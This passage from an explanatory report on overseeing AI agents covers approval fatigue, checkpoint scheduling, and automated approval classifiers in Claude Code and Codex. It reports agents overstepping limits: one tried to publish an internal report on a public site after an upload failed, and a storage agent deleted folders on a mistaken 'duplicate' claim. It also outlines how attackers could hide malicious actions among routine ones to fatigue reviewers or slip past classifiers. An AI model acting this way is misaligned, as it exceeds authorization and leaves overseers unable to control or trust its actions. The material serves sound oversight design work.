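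The percentages are not forecasts, because Turan's model assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The model is more useful for showing how an attacker could exploit fatigue. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 routine actions before the attack can succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

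Turan also had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may agree more, but an organisation that leaves each reviewer to decide what counts as risky can expect inconsistent decisions.

### When to check a long task

Some mistakes take a long time to fix only because the agent builds on them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the eight people it observed supervising agents went through the same stages. They looked at the result, searched for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Users often have to do this, because an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

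Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time to finish correctly. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and next checks after step *j*, the expected time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*ₘ × (*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)).

*C* is now the time the check takes, *P* is the chance that every step since *i* is right, and *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step *k*. The sum covers each step *m* where the first mistake might be, and *P*ₘ is the chance that it is there. *D*ₘ, *F*ₘ and *R*ₘ are the times needed to find the mistake, explain the correction and redo the work. The software works backwards from the last step to find the best next check from every point.

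In a five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time, and the other three succeed 85% or 90% of the time. A user who has verified step 1 should check again after steps 2 and 3, but can then wait until step 5.

Forty-eight people tried the method on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

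Each person completed seven trials, six of which contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look carefully. With a more reliable agent, the model would schedule fewer checks, and the saving would probably shrink.

A bigger limitation for oversight is that the model counts only time, and so assumes that the agent can redo anything it gets wrong. That assumption fails for permanent deletions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. The storage agent needed such a check before its first permanent deletion, even if a check at another step would have saved more time.

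### Handing approval to software

Prompts are expensive mainly because people answer them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier answers most of them instead. According to Anthropic, each action passes through a fixed order:

1. If it matches a rule that the user or their company wrote, the rule usually decides. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
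2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected settings files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or, in most cases, the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results so that instructions planted in them cannot reach it. This would have helped in the storage case, because the classifier would have received the instruction to cut the bill and the command to delete a folder, but not the agent's claim that the folder was a duplicate. That claim might well have persuaded the owner.

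In Anthropic's two-stage system, a fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

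The classifier is designed never to approve sending private data to an outside destination, even if the user asks, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. It also blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and permanently destroying files that existed before the session, but the user can lift these blocks by naming the exact action, not just by asking for a smaller cloud bill.

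When an action is blocked, the agent learns which rule it broke and tries another approach. Claude Code shows the user a notice and adds the action to a list, where the user can approve a retry. After repeated blocks, it returns to manual approval, but only until the user approves the waiting action. If the run has no way to ask anyone, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

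OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, in which a reviewing agent replaces the user as approver. OpenAI says this doesn't give Codex any new permissions. The agent reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

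### What the person still needs to know

If an agent asks the user only three questions in 10,000 actions, the user learns almost nothing from the questions about how the work is going. Reports then have to provide the information that frequent approval prompts used to show, even if people read those prompts badly.

A report of a blocked action should also tell the user what the agent did next. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked this. A notice that the check had blocked one upload would leave out the important part, that the agent was willing to make the report public to get the job done.

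Irreversible actions that the check allowed matter even more, because no person has reviewed them. When the check wrongly allows an action, it has usually misread the user's consent, so the report should quote the words the check took as permission. A user who reads "Deleted 212 photographs, on the basis of your request to cut the bill" can see at once that they never agreed to the deletion.

People also need to know what the check did not cover, such as edits in the project folder, and whether their restrictions are still in force. Anthropic warns that the classifier, like Summer Yue's agent, can lose a restriction stated in conversation when the software condenses a long session. A written deny rule survives, so it is a more reliable way to set a restriction that matters to the user.

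### How far to trust automated checks

The best argument for automated checks is that most people don't read approval prompts carefully and many avoid them altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had created standing permissions for shell commands, many broad enough to allow almost anything. An automated check, which isn't subject to fatigue, is a clear improvement on that. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

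The check can still miss many unauthorized actions when the user's instruction is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits in the project folder, which the classifier did not review. Of the actions it did review, it missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. It did worst on clean-up tasks, where it missed 93%.

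Ji and colleagues chose difficult cases, so their figures do not contradict Anthropic's. They also tested the version of the classifier available in April. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks devised with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. But a classifier that catches more attacks may not be better at judging vague instructions, and the storage agent had a vague instruction and a clean-up task.

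Most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that make the checks. Anthropic did commission an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which found that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, though these covered only 72 different attacks, each tried ten times. Willison, an independent developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data. OpenAI acknowledges that testers found ways to mislead its reviewing agent.

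People who oversee AI may also gradually lose their skills, a danger Bainbridge described in plant operators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both raise this concern. Removing routine prompts probably takes away little useful practice, since clicking "allow" hundreds of times seems to make people worse at noticing danger. The loss of skill is a more serious worry for the few decisions that remain. Someone who answers three questions a week will be less familiar with the work, yet those are the questions the software could not settle. Checking for planted errors and occasionally reviewing a full run would provide some of the missing practice, if the employer allows time for it.

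### Sorting the storage agent's actions

The surveying firm's owner could have set up the night's work like this.

| Action | Tier | Device |
|---|---|---|
| List folders, look up sizes, open files to compare them | Act freely | Audit log |
| Move a few files to the recycle bin | Act and notify | Morning digest, with a way to restore them |
| Move thousands of files to the recycle bin | Wait for approval | Approval prompt stating the total |
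| Permanently delete files | Wait for approval | One prompt about the method, with sample files side by side |
| Email staff or customers about their files | Wait for approval | Approval prompt showing the message |
| Delete the audit log or the backups | Never | A rule in the harness, outside the agent's control |

A stop control should work throughout, but with the owner asleep, the plan can't depend on it.

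Most of the 400 calls fall in the first row, so the agent could have worked all night without asking anything. In the morning it could have asked the one important question, whether files with the same name were safe to delete for good. Each night of waiting for the answer would have cost about 40 cents, because the saving was $12 a month. If the method had even a 1% chance of destroying a folder worth $5,000, and the owner had a 50% chance of noticing, the prompt would have been worth $25.

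The owner should approve the method only for the folders the agent has listed. AWS recommends limiting any standing approval to a specific command or resource and making it revocable. General approval to delete duplicates would also cover next month's photographs, which the camera will again number from IMG_0001.
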